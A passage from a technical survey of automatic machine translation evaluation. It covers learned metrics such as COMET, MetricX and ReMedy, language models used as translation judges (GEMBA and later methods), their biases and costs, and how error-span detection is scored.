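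*COMET* also describes a ranking variant, which learns from pairs of translations instead of scores. For each source text, the training data contains a better translation h⁺ and a worse one h⁻. The variant has no final network. It adjusts XLM-RoBERTa so that better translations end up closer to the reference and the source. With d for the distance between two vectors, the loss for the reference is

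max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

and COMET adds the same expression with s in place of r. The margin ε is the lead that the better translation should have. If ε is 1 and Translation B is 2.0 from the reference while A is 2.5 away, the loss is 2.0 − 2.5 + 1, or 0.5. It reaches zero only when A is at least 1 farther away than B. To score a new translation, the variant takes the harmonic mean of its distances to the source and the reference, and converts the result so that closer translations score nearer to 1.

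Unbabel trained three versions of COMET on different kinds of human judgment and tested them on WMT's 2019 data. The table shows τ, averaged over eight target languages for translation out of English and seven source languages for translation into English. BERTScore here uses the same XLM-RoBERTa model as COMET.

| Metric | Human judgments used in training | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
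| BLEU | None | 0.359 | 0.215 |
| BERTScore | None | 0.497 | 0.304 |
| YiSi-1 | None | 0.484 | 0.326 |
| BLEURT | WMT ratings | – | 0.325 |
| COMET-HTER | 173,000 corrected translations | 0.503 | 0.287 |
| COMET-MQM | 12,000 error-annotated chat messages | 0.521 | 0.307 |
| COMET-RANK | WMT rankings from 2017 and 2018 | 0.587 | 0.333 |

COMET-RANK did much better than the untrained metrics for translation out of English, but barely better than YiSi-1 for translation into English. It also had an advantage over the other two versions because it was trained on the same kind of judgment that the test used. COMET-MQM did better than BERTScore or nearly as well, though it was trained on only 12,000 examples, none of them translations into English.

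To measure how much the source text contributed to these results, Unbabel trained the ranking variant with and without it, using only translations out of English. Including the source raised τ by 0.02 to 0.05 for translation out of English and by 0.11 to 0.15 for translation into English. Part of the larger gain probably arose because the training data for the version without the source contained no English.

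Most researchers now use "COMET" to mean COMET-22, a regression model. Lavie and colleagues describe it as a larger XLM-RoBERTa trained on WMT's slider ratings from 2017 to 2019 and on a collection made for quality estimation.

### CometKiwi: the same idea without a reference

Because COMET also compares the translation with the source, it can in principle work without the reference. CometKiwi, also from 2022, uses the same training data as COMET-22 but receives only the source and the translation. It processes the two texts together, as BLEURT does with the reference and the translation, so the network can relate individual words in one text to words in the other before scoring the translation.

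In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from leaving out the reference. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) collects results that show a larger loss on WMT's 2022 data. The full CometKiwi entry, which averaged six models and used no reference, ranked 78.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 83.9% for COMET-22's five models. For single segments, the tie-calibrated accuracies were 55.5% and 57.3%. These losses are small given that CometKiwi can score translations of texts that nobody has translated before.

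### MetricX: bigger networks and two kinds of ratings

Google's MetricX is also a regression model, but much larger. Up to the 2024 version, it used mT5, a multilingual network with 13 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as COMET-22. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Juraska, Domhan and colleagues replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma normally generates text one token at a time, but they converted it into an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and added a regression head, a final layer that outputs a number instead of a word.

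MetricX has to learn from two very different collections of ratings. WMT's slider ratings from 2015 to 2023 cover nearly 50 language pairs, but most of the raters were not experts. Its MQM annotations come from professionals, but by 2024 they covered only seven pairs. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 in two stages:

1. The network learned from standardised slider ratings.
2. It then learned from equal amounts of MQM scores and raw slider ratings, with a label in each input for the kind of score to predict.

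Both stages also included artificial examples of faults that are rare in WMT's data, such as missing punctuation or a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

The label lets one network predict both MQM and ESA scores. ESA was too new to supply training data, so slider ratings on the same 0 to 100 scale were used instead. For English-to-German segments, accuracy was 50.4% after training on slider ratings alone, 54.7% after training on MQM alone, and 55.7% with the two-stage method. Using only MQM scores in the second stage made the metric worse at ranking systems for the languages with ESA ratings.

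The main version of MetricX-25 improved on MetricX-24's segment-level accuracy, from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese into Chinese and from 53.2% to 55.5% for English into German. At the system level, it did better for Japanese into Chinese but worse for English into German and Spanish. These comparisons are uncertain because the team had only enough computing resources to run each experiment once, and results can change with the random starting weights.

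### ReMedy: learning from preferences

Human scores are inconsistent targets for regression because raters often disagree. Tan and Monz cite agreement between annotators of only τ = 0.2 to 0.45 on WMT's MQM data. If one rater gives a translation 60 and another gives it 80, minimizing squared error trains the network to predict about 70, even if both raters prefer that translation to an alternative. Their metric, ReMedy, therefore learns which of two translations people rated higher, as COMET's ranking variant did. Its method comes from the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences.

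ReMedy gives each translation a score r, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

Here r⁺ is the score of the translation that people preferred, r⁻ is the score of the other one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is the difference between the two human ratings, so a stronger preference requires a larger gap between r⁺ and r⁻. Leaving m aside, if ReMedy scores Translation B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. ReMedy trains on pairs but can then score a single translation.

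Because this loss depends only on differences between scores, it does not limit the scores themselves. In Tan and Monz's first attempt, the scores grew throughout training until they averaged 17.2, and the metric worked badly. They added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3, which raised the average of system-level and segment-level accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%.

COMET-22 is the fairest comparison for a metric learned from preferences, since both can use the same XLM-RoBERTa model. The table shows accuracy on three language pairs from WMT's 2022 data.

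| Metric | Parameters | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, single model | 0.5 billion | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy, same network | 0.5 billion | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| MetricX | 13 billion | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 91.2% | 58.9% |
| ReMedy, Gemma 2, no reference | 9 billion | 89.4% | 57.8% |

With the same network, learning from preferences improved results by 3 points at the system level and about 1 point at the segment level. The larger improvement came with a bigger and newer network. ReMedy still depends on noisy scores, because Tan and Monz derived both the preferences and the margins from them. In their tests, the margin made segment-level results slightly better and system-level results slightly worse.

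### New subjects and unusual errors

A learned metric can fail on texts unlike those in its training data. WMT's test sets have often contained news, so a metric trained on old WMT data has an easier task when tested on new WMT data than it would when scoring translations for a hospital.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgments of biomedical translations in 11 translation directions. Correlations from different test sets are hard to compare because one set may be harder, so the researchers measured how far each metric's correlation with human judgments exceeded the average for BLEU, chrF and TER on the same texts. Trained metrics such as COMET had a much smaller lead on biomedical texts than on WMT's, and some fell below the average. BERTScore,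 which is not trained on ratings, showed no such drop.

COMET still agreed with the annotators better than any other metric in the biomedical test, so the result is no reason to go back to BLEU. Adding just 1,000 biomedical judgments to COMET's training reduced the weakness, raising its τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Further training of XLM-RoBERTa on biomedical text without ratings improved BERTScore but not COMET, which suggests that COMET's problem came from the ratings it was trained on, not from its knowledge of medical language. The study covered only one new subject and assumed that word matching works equally well on every subject.

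Learned metrics can also miss errors that rarely occur in rated translations. Tan and Monz tested several metrics on ACES, a collection of good and faulty translations in 146 language pairs. The scores below range from 1, if the metric always prefers the good translation, to −1, if it always prefers the faulty one.

| Type of error | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX | ReMedy, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
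| Omission | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Mistranslation | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Wrong language | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.31 |

Training on human ratings made metrics much better at detecting mistranslations. For omissions, the kind of error in Translation A, COMET-22 was hardly better than chrF. When the error was text in the wrong language, COMET-22 and MetricX scored the faulty version higher about two times out of three. Multilingual networks give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, which helps COMET compare a translation with its source but probably also makes this error harder to detect. MetricX-25 receives the names of both languages with each text, partly to help it distinguish acceptable untranslated words from errors.

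### Languages with few ratings

Most of the world's languages have no translation ratings for a metric to learn from. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several reference-free metrics on professional translations between 204 language varieties, in 41,412 directions. After scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, good translations should have scored close to 1 in every direction. The averages were 0.62 for MetricX-24, 0.55 for ReMedy, and about 0.33 for both CometKiwi and xCOMET, a metric related to COMET that also marks errors. Scores were higher for target languages that a metric's documentation listed as supported.

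This test measured only the level of the scores. A metric that scores all Wolof translations too low might still rank them correctly, so the results don't show how well any of these metrics agrees with human raters. They do show that using the same threshold to reject bad translations in every language would throw away many good ones in poorly supported languages.

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, which compared scores with human judgments and included many new languages, YiSi-1 and other untrained metrics overtook the trained ones on single segments. Lavie and colleagues also report that, on separate test sets, metric scores agreed poorly with human judgments for languages with few resources. Tan and Monz found ReMedy slightly worse than MetricX and xCOMET on part of the 2024 data, mostly for translation into Hindi and Icelandic, but better for some very small languages, such as Livonian.

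### Scores that depend on the script

COMET scores may not be comparable between languages with different writing systems. Salvin and Hingmire tested COMET-22 on translations from English into five Indian languages, with 1,400 rated translations for each language (*Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, 2026). They converted the translations and references into Latin letters, which changed the spelling but not the content, and scored them again. The table shows average COMET scores, multiplied by 100, and how well COMET's ranking of the translations correlated with the human annotators' ranking.

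| Language | Score, own script | Score, Latin letters | Correlation, own script | Correlation, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Annotators found no errors in either the Malayalam or the Hindi translation of an English sentence about hydrogen ions, but COMET gave the Malayalam version 95.6 and the Hindi version 33.0.

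Salvin and Hingmire blame the tokeniser, which splits words into pieces before the network processes them. XLM-RoBERTa's tokeniser has few whole words for these languages, and it breaks words written in Latin letters into even smaller, less informative pieces. For Tamil, the number of pieces per word rose by 78%. The correlations of BLEU, chrF and TER, which don't depend on this tokeniser, fell by less than 0.07.

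The experiment clearly shows that COMET handles these languages badly in Latin letters, but it is weaker evidence about how COMET handles their own scripts. Whether a language used the script shared by Hindi and Marathi accounted for 22.9% of the variation in the original scores, but only 1.5% after conversion to Latin letters. The script may have caused the difference, but COMET also became worse at telling good translations from bad ones after conversion, which could also have narrowed the gap. Gujarati had the highest scores in its own script even though the tokeniser splits its words the most, so more splitting doesn't necessarily mean lower scores.

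The correction, COMET-QN, ranks each translation's score within its language and script, then replaces it with the score at the same rank in a shared distribution. The middle Hindi score and the middle Malayalam score, for example, become equal. With all the translations pooled, in both scripts, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.300 to 0.399. The correlation within each language did not change, because the method preserves the order of the scores and so cannot correct mistakes in it. The method also assumes that the translations are equally good in every language, so it would erase a real difference in quality between languages.

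### Long texts

XLM-RoBERTa can process only about 512 tokens at once, enough for a paragraph but not for a chapter. Tan and Monz set the same limit for ReMedy. Text beyond the limit normally has no effect on the score. Even within the limit, COMET averages the vectors of all the tokens, so a single wrong word in a long paragraph probably changes the score less than it would in a short sentence.

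Gemma 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but a long input can still differ from the training data. Earlier versions of MetricX never predicted an error score above 25, the old maximum under MQM. WMT has since removed that cap for long segments, whose errors can add up to more than 25, and Juraska and colleagues removed it from MetricX-25.

SEGALE, a method from 2025, avoids the problem by dividing a long document and its translation into sentences, matching corresponding sentences, and scoring each match with an existing metric. The method also works when a translator has merged or split sentences, though a matching error could look like a translation error. Nvidia entered a related metric, SEGALE-QE, in WMT's 2025 evaluation. It used a version of Gemma 3 trained on human judgments and needed no reference translation.

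### Versions, settings and a single number

Two papers that both report "COMET" may have used different metrics. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, warn that scores can also depend on the software version and numerical precision. They list empty translations and output in the wrong language among the inputs that cause unexpected behaviour. COMET also has no built-in way to use several references. Their program sacreCOMET prints a line that records the model and software settings, as sacreBLEU does for BLEU settings.

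Even a correctly reported score comes without an explanation. If COMET gives Translation A 0.70, a reader can't tell from the score whether the missing "not" lowered it or something else did.

Learned metrics are cheap to run compared with human evaluation, but they depend on years of human ratings. MetricX-25 was trained on nine years of slider ratings and four years of MQM annotations, and each new subject or language may need further ratings. The linguists who annotated the biomedical texts earned between $27.50 and $37.50 an hour. Computing costs have grown too. Unbabel trained each of the original COMET models on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Tan and Monz used four H100s, which are far more powerful and expensive.

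## Asking a language model for a score

COMET and MetricX had to be trained on years of human ratings. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4 had no special training in rating translations, but they could translate. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) reasoned in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* that a model able to translate might also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. In their method, which they called GEMBA, they described the task to the model in plain English and asked for a score.

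### The first GEMBA prompts

The main prompt is a request to score a translation between two named languages from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". It includes the source text, the translation and, in some versions, a human reference. Each request covers one segment, and the model returns a number.

For the running example, the model would receive "Der Ausschuss hat den Plan am Montag nicht genehmigt" and a translation. It might score Translation A ("The committee did approve the plan on Monday") at 20 and Translation B ("On Monday the panel rejected the proposal") at 95. These scores are invented. Without a reference, the model has to detect from the German sentence that A omits "nicht" ("not").

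Kocmi and Federmann also tried a 0 to 100 scale with descriptions of the levels in between, a rating of one to five stars, and a choice of five verbal labels. Four stars meant "Most meaning preserved with possibly few grammar mistakes", which is literally true of Translation A. Like WMT's old adequacy scale, these instructions had no rule for scoring a translation that reverses the meaning.

They tested nine GPT models. GPT-2 and Ada, the weakest version of GPT-3, did not give usable answers. Ada once replied with a made-up rating scale. Babbage and Curie, two stronger versions of GPT-3, usually answered with a score, but their scores were close to random. Only GPT-3.5 and later models could do the task. The table shows results for GPT-4 with the main prompt on WMT's 2022 data, measured against experts' MQM scores.

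| Metric | Reference | System pairs ranked correctly | τ, English–German segments | τ, Chinese–English segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA | Yes | 89.8% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GEMBA | No | 87.6% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| MetricX | Yes | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 83.9% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| CometKiwi | No | 78.8% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | Yes | 70.8% | 0.17 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 ranked translation systems more accurately than any of the trained metrics did, even without a reference, but it was no better than the best of them on single segments. The answers were almost certainly not in its training data, because OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of that data and WMT released the test set in December 2022.

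GEMBA needed no human ratings for training, and its users could change what it measured by rewriting the prompt. A hospital, for example, could add that any translation that reverses a dosage instruction must score 0. To train COMET to do the same, the hospital would have to collect rated examples of such errors. With GEMBA, it would still need some human ratings to check that the new prompt worked.

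The original prompts and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. Most later versions, such as GEMBA-MQM, also from 2023, have the model look for errors before a score is calculated. WMT's 2025 automatic ranking used two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with GEMBA-ESA, which follows the ESA method for human annotators.

### Round numbers and ties

GPT-4 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only a few. With a reference, it gave 53% of segments a score of 95, and 83% a score of 90, 95 or 100. Without a reference, 61% of segments scored 95. This is why GEMBA produced so many ties in Deutsch and colleagues' tests.

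Tied segment scores do little harm when the aim is to compare systems. If one system gets 95 on 70% of its segments and 80 on the rest, it averages 90.5. A system that gets 95 on 60% and 80 on the rest averages 89. But if two translations of the same sentence both get 95, the scores don't show a user which is better.

Newer models do the same. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, found visible gaps between the scores that four recent models gave, while scores from trained metrics were spread smoothly. Human annotators also preferred round numbers, especially for English-to-Italian translations, so the models may be reproducing a human tendency.

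### Sensitivity to wording

A request for a score can be phrased in many ways. In *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, Leiter and Eger (2024) tested 720 prompts on seven models that anyone can download. They combined 24 task descriptions, some polite, some sceptical and some threatening, with ten answer formats and three ways of answering: giving the score directly, thinking step by step first, or describing the model's emotions and then thinking step by step.

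No combination suited every model. Among the most successful prompts for Llama 3 70B, 90% specified a verbal label, such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous", compared with only 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2. Replacing a scale of 0 to 100 with one of −100 to 100 hardly affected the models' ranking, but a scale of −1 to +1 could affect it strongly. A comparison that uses a single prompt may therefore mainly show which model that prompt suits.

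Searching for a better prompt did not make up for the lack of training on human annotations. On WMT's 2023 English-to-German data, the best of the selected templates reached a τ of 0.375, compared with 0.391 for a GEMBA-MQM prompt and 0.531 for xCOMET, which had that training.

Stronger models appear to be less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In Kocmi and Federmann's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo's system-level accuracy ranged from 62% to 89% across eight prompts, and GPT-4's only from 88% to 91%. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mark errors in two Russian translations of each of 300 English texts, and checked whether the resulting scores put the better translation first. The scores did so between 55% and 63% of the time, depending on which of eight prompts was used. The choice of model now seems to matter more than the wording. When Popov and colleagues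 kept the prompt the same and compared 12 models, the results ranged from 53% for Qwen-235B to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did about as well as a human expert.

Showing the model both translations at once also helped in some cases, as it does with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 68% to 73% and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 66%.

### Models that change without notice

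Most of the strongest judges are closed models that run on their developers' computers, so the developers can change them at any time. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) reports good results from GPT-4o in December 2024, but in May 2025 what appeared to be the same model did so much worse that it was no longer suitable. Only going back to an older, fixed version restored the original results. The paper gives no figures for the decline.

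Specifying a fixed version prevents this problem until the developer withdraws that version, after which nobody can reproduce the scores.

### Favouring their own translations

Language models now also produce many of the translations being evaluated, so a model may have to score its own work. High scores may mean that the model is biased or that its translations are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing those scores with independent judgments of the same translations.

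*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports a large bias in a system for translating classical texts. In all 12 versions tested, the system's own judge scored the translations 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge did. But this compares only two judges, and the system's own judge may simply have been more lenient. The system may also have selected translations that its judge overrated.

*M-GATE* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared English sentences with versions that various models had translated into another language and back. On average, the judges slightly favoured their own developer's models, but nearly all the bias came from the Google judge. The judges compared only English with English, so the result may not apply to judging a translation against a source text in another language.

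The bias may be worse in languages with little training text. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) explains that models use a narrow set of phrases in these languages, which makes their output easier for them to recognise. In that study the same model also wrote the source texts, and it tended to avoid sentences it could not translate well. *FiRE* (2026) suggests that models prefer their own style because their training included so much of their own output. Using judges from several developers should reduce the problem, though they could still share a preference for machine-written text.

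### Ten judgments instead of one

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can judge the same translation differently each time. Junczys-Dowmunt's metric, GEMBA-v2, uses this variation by judging every segment ten times. GPT-4.1-mini receives the whole source document, lists the errors in one segment and labels each as critical, major or minor. A program then adds up the penalties, which are 25 for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

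In one example, the English headline was "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition". The German translation treated "water center" as a noun, as if the exhibition were about a centre for water. The ten penalties, from best to worst, were 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 11, 11, 11, 50 and 55. GEMBA-v2 combines them in two steps:

1. It removes any score more than two standard deviations from the average, in this case the 55.
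2. It takes a weighted average of the rest, in which the best score has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

The result is 8.5, compared with 12.6 for an ordinary average of the nine scores. Milder judgments get more weight because language models often report errors that aren't there. Using the mildest judgment alone would miss real errors that the model finds only some of the time. Combining ten judgments also produces more distinct scores, and so fewer ties.

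On WMT's 2024 data, GEMBA-v2 had the highest average agreement with human scores, at 0.728, just ahead of MetricX-24 at 0.725. Single runs scored between 0.716 and 0.723, so making ten times as many requests improved agreement by only about 0.01. GEMBA-v2 ranked first at scoring English-to-German segments but sixteenth at ranking English-to-German systems, whereas the original GEMBA was stronger at ranking systems than at scoring segments.

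### Reasoning and debate

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *TASER*, Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 detailed instructions for scoring translations and tested it on the 2024 data. o3's soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems was between 0.864 and 0.872, compared with 0.861 for xCOMET and 0.846 for GEMBA-ESA. The best result, 0.872, came without a reference and with o3 set to low reasoning effort. High effort without a reference gave 0.867, so more reasoning did not help.

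This is weak evidence that reasoning itself caused the gain. Maheswaran and colleagues did not try their prompt on an ordinary language model, so the prompt may account for some of the gain. They also warn that o3's training data may have included the 2024 test data. They present the visible reasoning as an advantage over other metrics, but OpenAI does not let users read o3's intermediate steps.

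Feng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *M-MAD*, had several copies of GPT-4o mini argue about each translation:

1. Four copies look for errors separately, one each for accuracy, fluency, style and terminology.
2. For each of these areas, two more copies debate how serious the errors are. One starts by defending the first assessment and the other by opposing it. If they can't agree, the first assessment stands.
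3. A final copy removes duplicates and combines the results, and the score follows from the number of major and minor errors.

M-MAD's average score across several measures on WMT's 2023 data was 0.814, compared with 0.784 for GEMBA-MQM using the same model and 0.826 for the best version of xCOMET. Most of the improvement came from dividing up the work. On Chinese-to-English translations, removing this division lowered the score by 0.041, while removing the debate lowered it by only 0.006. When Feng and colleagues applied existing debate methods to GEMBA-MQM's assessments without dividing them, the results got worse.

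One of their examples suggests debate can also hide a real error. A translation of a watch review left out the closing remark that the watch suits the buyer and makes an impressive gift. The first copy correctly marked this as a major omission, but the debate reduced it to a minor one. The final penalty of 4 matched the human annotators' penalty, but they had missed the omission and marked only four awkward words.

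M-MAD also needs so many requests that Feng and colleagues could not afford to test it with stronger models.

### Small models on a local computer

Companies may be unable to send confidential documents to an outside provider. Guttmann and colleagues tested three open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card with up to 32 gigabytes of memory. They asked each model to score the translation, mark its errors and correct them in a single request. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy on WMT's 2025 data, averaged over translation from Czech into German and from English into Italian and Ukrainian.

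| Metric | Accuracy for ranking systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.82 |
| COMET-22 (without Italian) | 0.73 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 0.72 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.71 |
| CometKiwi | 0.60 |

The two larger open models came close to GEMBA-v2 and were well ahead of the trained metrics. On single segments, however, all three open models did worse than the trained metrics, so they are better suited to choosing a translation system than to deciding which sentences to correct.

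Guttmann and colleagues also report that the models outperformed human annotators, whose agreement with each other was 0.71. However, the researchers compared one annotator with another, but compared each model with the average of both annotators, which is a less noisy standard and therefore favours the models.

### What a judgment costs

Popov and colleagues calculated what it would cost to evaluate 10,000 English-to-Russian translations in 2026. The human raters and the language models both marked errors and gave scores.

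| Evaluator | Cost of 10,000 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Professional linguist | $48,920 |
| Bilingual person without translation training | $6,500 to $6,865 |
| Three language models, with one of them merging the results | $1,720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 |
| GPT-5.4 | $85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $20 |

GPT-5.4 therefore costs less than a cent per translation, while a professional costs nearly five dollars. The gap is this large partly because the human procedure was unusually slow. The professionals spent about 21 minutes on each translation, while annotators in the first ESA study typically took 34 seconds per paragraph. A simpler human evaluation would cost less, but still more than GPT-5.4.

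A judge that only gives scores needs less computing than one that also lists errors. Garland and Berger designed Pterodactyl, for WMT's 2026 evaluation, to be as cheap as possible. It uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and requests only a score, with no list of errors or explanation. To reduce the number of tokens, it sends up to 20 segments at a time, all translated by the same system. Scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

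Garland and Berger could not tell whether newer models would handle very small languages better, so they entered a second version that used GPT-5.6 Terra with a little reasoning for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. This raised the output to 11.5 million tokens. To test prompts for Northern Sámi, they took 2,000 segments and damaged half of them by adding and deleting words, changing punctuation and inserting source text. They treated the other half as free of errors, but neither could read Northern Sámi to check.

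## Finding the errors: automatic error-span detection

Automatic error-span detection shows an editor which words in a translation may be wrong, which a score such as COMET's doesn't do. If a program marks "did approve" in Translation A ("The committee did approve the plan on Monday") as a major error, the editor can compare those two words with the German and insert "not", or dismiss the mark if it is mistaken. Adding up the penalties for the marked errors, as under MQM, also gives a score.

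Earlier quality-estimation programs labelled every word OK or BAD. They usually learned to do this from translations corrected by human editors, with the changed words counted as BAD. These labels don't show how serious an error is, or whether three BAD words in a row are one mistake or three. A missing "not" gets no label unless the program also labels the gaps between words.

Marked errors might also help a program correct a translation. Lavie and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 6,000 translations from English into six languages. In one baseline, the language model Gemma 3 corrected the translations using errors that another program had marked. In the other, it translated the source from scratch, ignoring the marks and the existing translation. Neither baseline changed the average CometKiwi score. A competitor's system that blanked out the marked words and had a language model fill the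 gaps made the translations slightly worse. These results rest on a metric instead of human judgment, but they suggest that automatic marks are not yet accurate enough to guide corrections.

### Tagging every token

xCOMET, which Guerreiro and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends COMET so that one network predicts both a score and the errors. For each token of the translation, it predicts whether the token is correct or belongs to a minor, major or critical error. Neighbouring tokens with an error label form a span. The network can work from the source, a reference or both, and its two versions have 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters.

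Because MQM annotations are much scarcer than slider ratings, Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET in three stages:

1. It learned to predict scores from slider ratings.
2. It learned to label tokens and predict scores from MQM annotations, with more weight on the labels.
3. It continued on a smaller set of high-quality MQM annotations, with more weight on the scores.

Tagging gives an exact location for each error because every label belongs to a token. But xCOMET gives no reason for a mark, and it can only mark words that appear in the translation. For Translation A, the best it can do is label "did approve".

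### Writing the errors out

A language model can instead write a list of errors as text. AutoMQM and GEMBA-MQM, both from 2023, use a prompt with brief MQM-style instructions and a few worked examples. For Translation A, the model might list the missing "nicht" as a major accuracy error. This method needs no training on human annotations, and the list can include omissions and an explanation of each error.

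Because language models often report errors that aren't there, a later method, MQM-APE, has a model correct each reported error and counts the error only if the correction improves the translation. For example, if the model marked "rejected" in Translation B as an error, MQM-APE would change it to "did not approve" and compare the two versions. If the new version was no better, it would discard the reported error. However, this method needs several requests for every segment.

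Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, found that describing more error types in the prompt helped a model find more errors but also produced more false alarms. They trained a small program to choose which types to describe for each translation. With it, the language model Qwen3-8B found close to 70% of the wrong words in Chinese-to-English translations, but its overall score implies that annotators had marked fewer than a quarter of the words it marked.

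Generated lists create another problem, because a program has to find the quoted words in the translation. If a model reports an error in "the" and the sentence contains "the" twice, the program can't tell which one is wrong. In one set of English-to-German annotations, Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the marked spans occurred more than once in their text. Their detector, GemSpanEval, therefore quotes enough surrounding text to identify the location, such as "approve the plan" for the second "the". AIP, an entry in WMT's 2025 task, had OpenAI's reasoning models copy the translation and insert numbered tags around the errors, with an empty pair of tags for missing text.

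GemSpanEval is a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on WMT's MQM annotations. On the 2024 data, its average F1 over three language pairs was 20.3 out of 100, compared with 20.5 for the larger xCOMET. For Japanese into Chinese, Gemma 3 without fine-tuning beat both. Juraska and colleagues attribute the limited benefit of fine-tuning to differences in how people mark errors across years and languages. Even after they added the Japanese-to-Chinese test annotations to the training data, the model reproduced them with an F1 of only 37.

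*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a similar result. A detector trained only on human annotations was barely better than the baseline, perhaps because the annotations were inconsistent. The developers instead trained the detector on errors marked by a strong language model.

### What counts as finding an error

Researchers usually test these programs with precision, the share of a program's marks that match a human mark, and recall, the share of human marks that the program finds. F1 combines the two, as in BERTScore. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult.

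Suppose a translation reads "The committee did approve the plan on Tuesday." A person marks "did approve" (11 characters, including the space) and "Tuesday" (7 characters). A program marks "approve" (7) and "on Tuesday" (10). There are at least four ways to score this:

- **Exact match:** Neither of the program's marks has the same start and end as a human mark, so F1 is 0.
- **Any overlap:** Each mark shares at least one character with a different human mark, so F1 is 1.
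- **Partial credit:** Precision is the average of 7/7 and 7/10, or 0.85. Recall is the average of 7/11 and 7/7, or 0.82. F1 is 0.83.
- **Character count:** The program and the person agree on 14 characters. Precision is 14/17 and recall is 14/18, so F1 is 0.80.

The next table adds two programs. One finds only the wrong day, and the other marks most of the sentence as a single error.

| Marked by the program | Exact match | Any overlap | Partial credit | Character count |
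|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" and "on Tuesday" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| "did approve the plan on Tuesday" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Which of the last two programs ranks higher depends on the formula. Counting characters favours the long mark because it covers everything the person marked. With partial credit, a mark can match only one human error, and only 11 of this mark's 31 characters belong to the error it matches.

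Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, showed that this happens with real programs. They made detectors less precise by lengthening every mark at both ends. Scores rose under the any-overlap rule, so a developer could improve a result by marking more text. Exact matching had the opposite fault, since adding a few characters reduced F1 almost to zero. They also objected to counting characters, as WMT did in 2025, because it gives long errors more weight than short ones, even though an error's severity under MQM and ESA does not depend on its length.

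The method of averaging matters even more. A researcher can calculate F1 for each translation and average the results, or pool the marks from all translations and calculate F1 once. In the MQM data that Perrella and colleagues examined, between 19% and 77% of translations had no human marks. On each of these, a program gets an F1 of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 otherwise. When Perrella's team deleted some of a program's marks at random, its average F1 per translation went up, while its pooled F1 went down, as it should.

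The table shows how four of the 13 programs in the comparison ranked on the MQM part of WMT's 2025 data. AutoLQA-4.1 is a GPT model that the translation company Phrase fine-tuned to mark errors.

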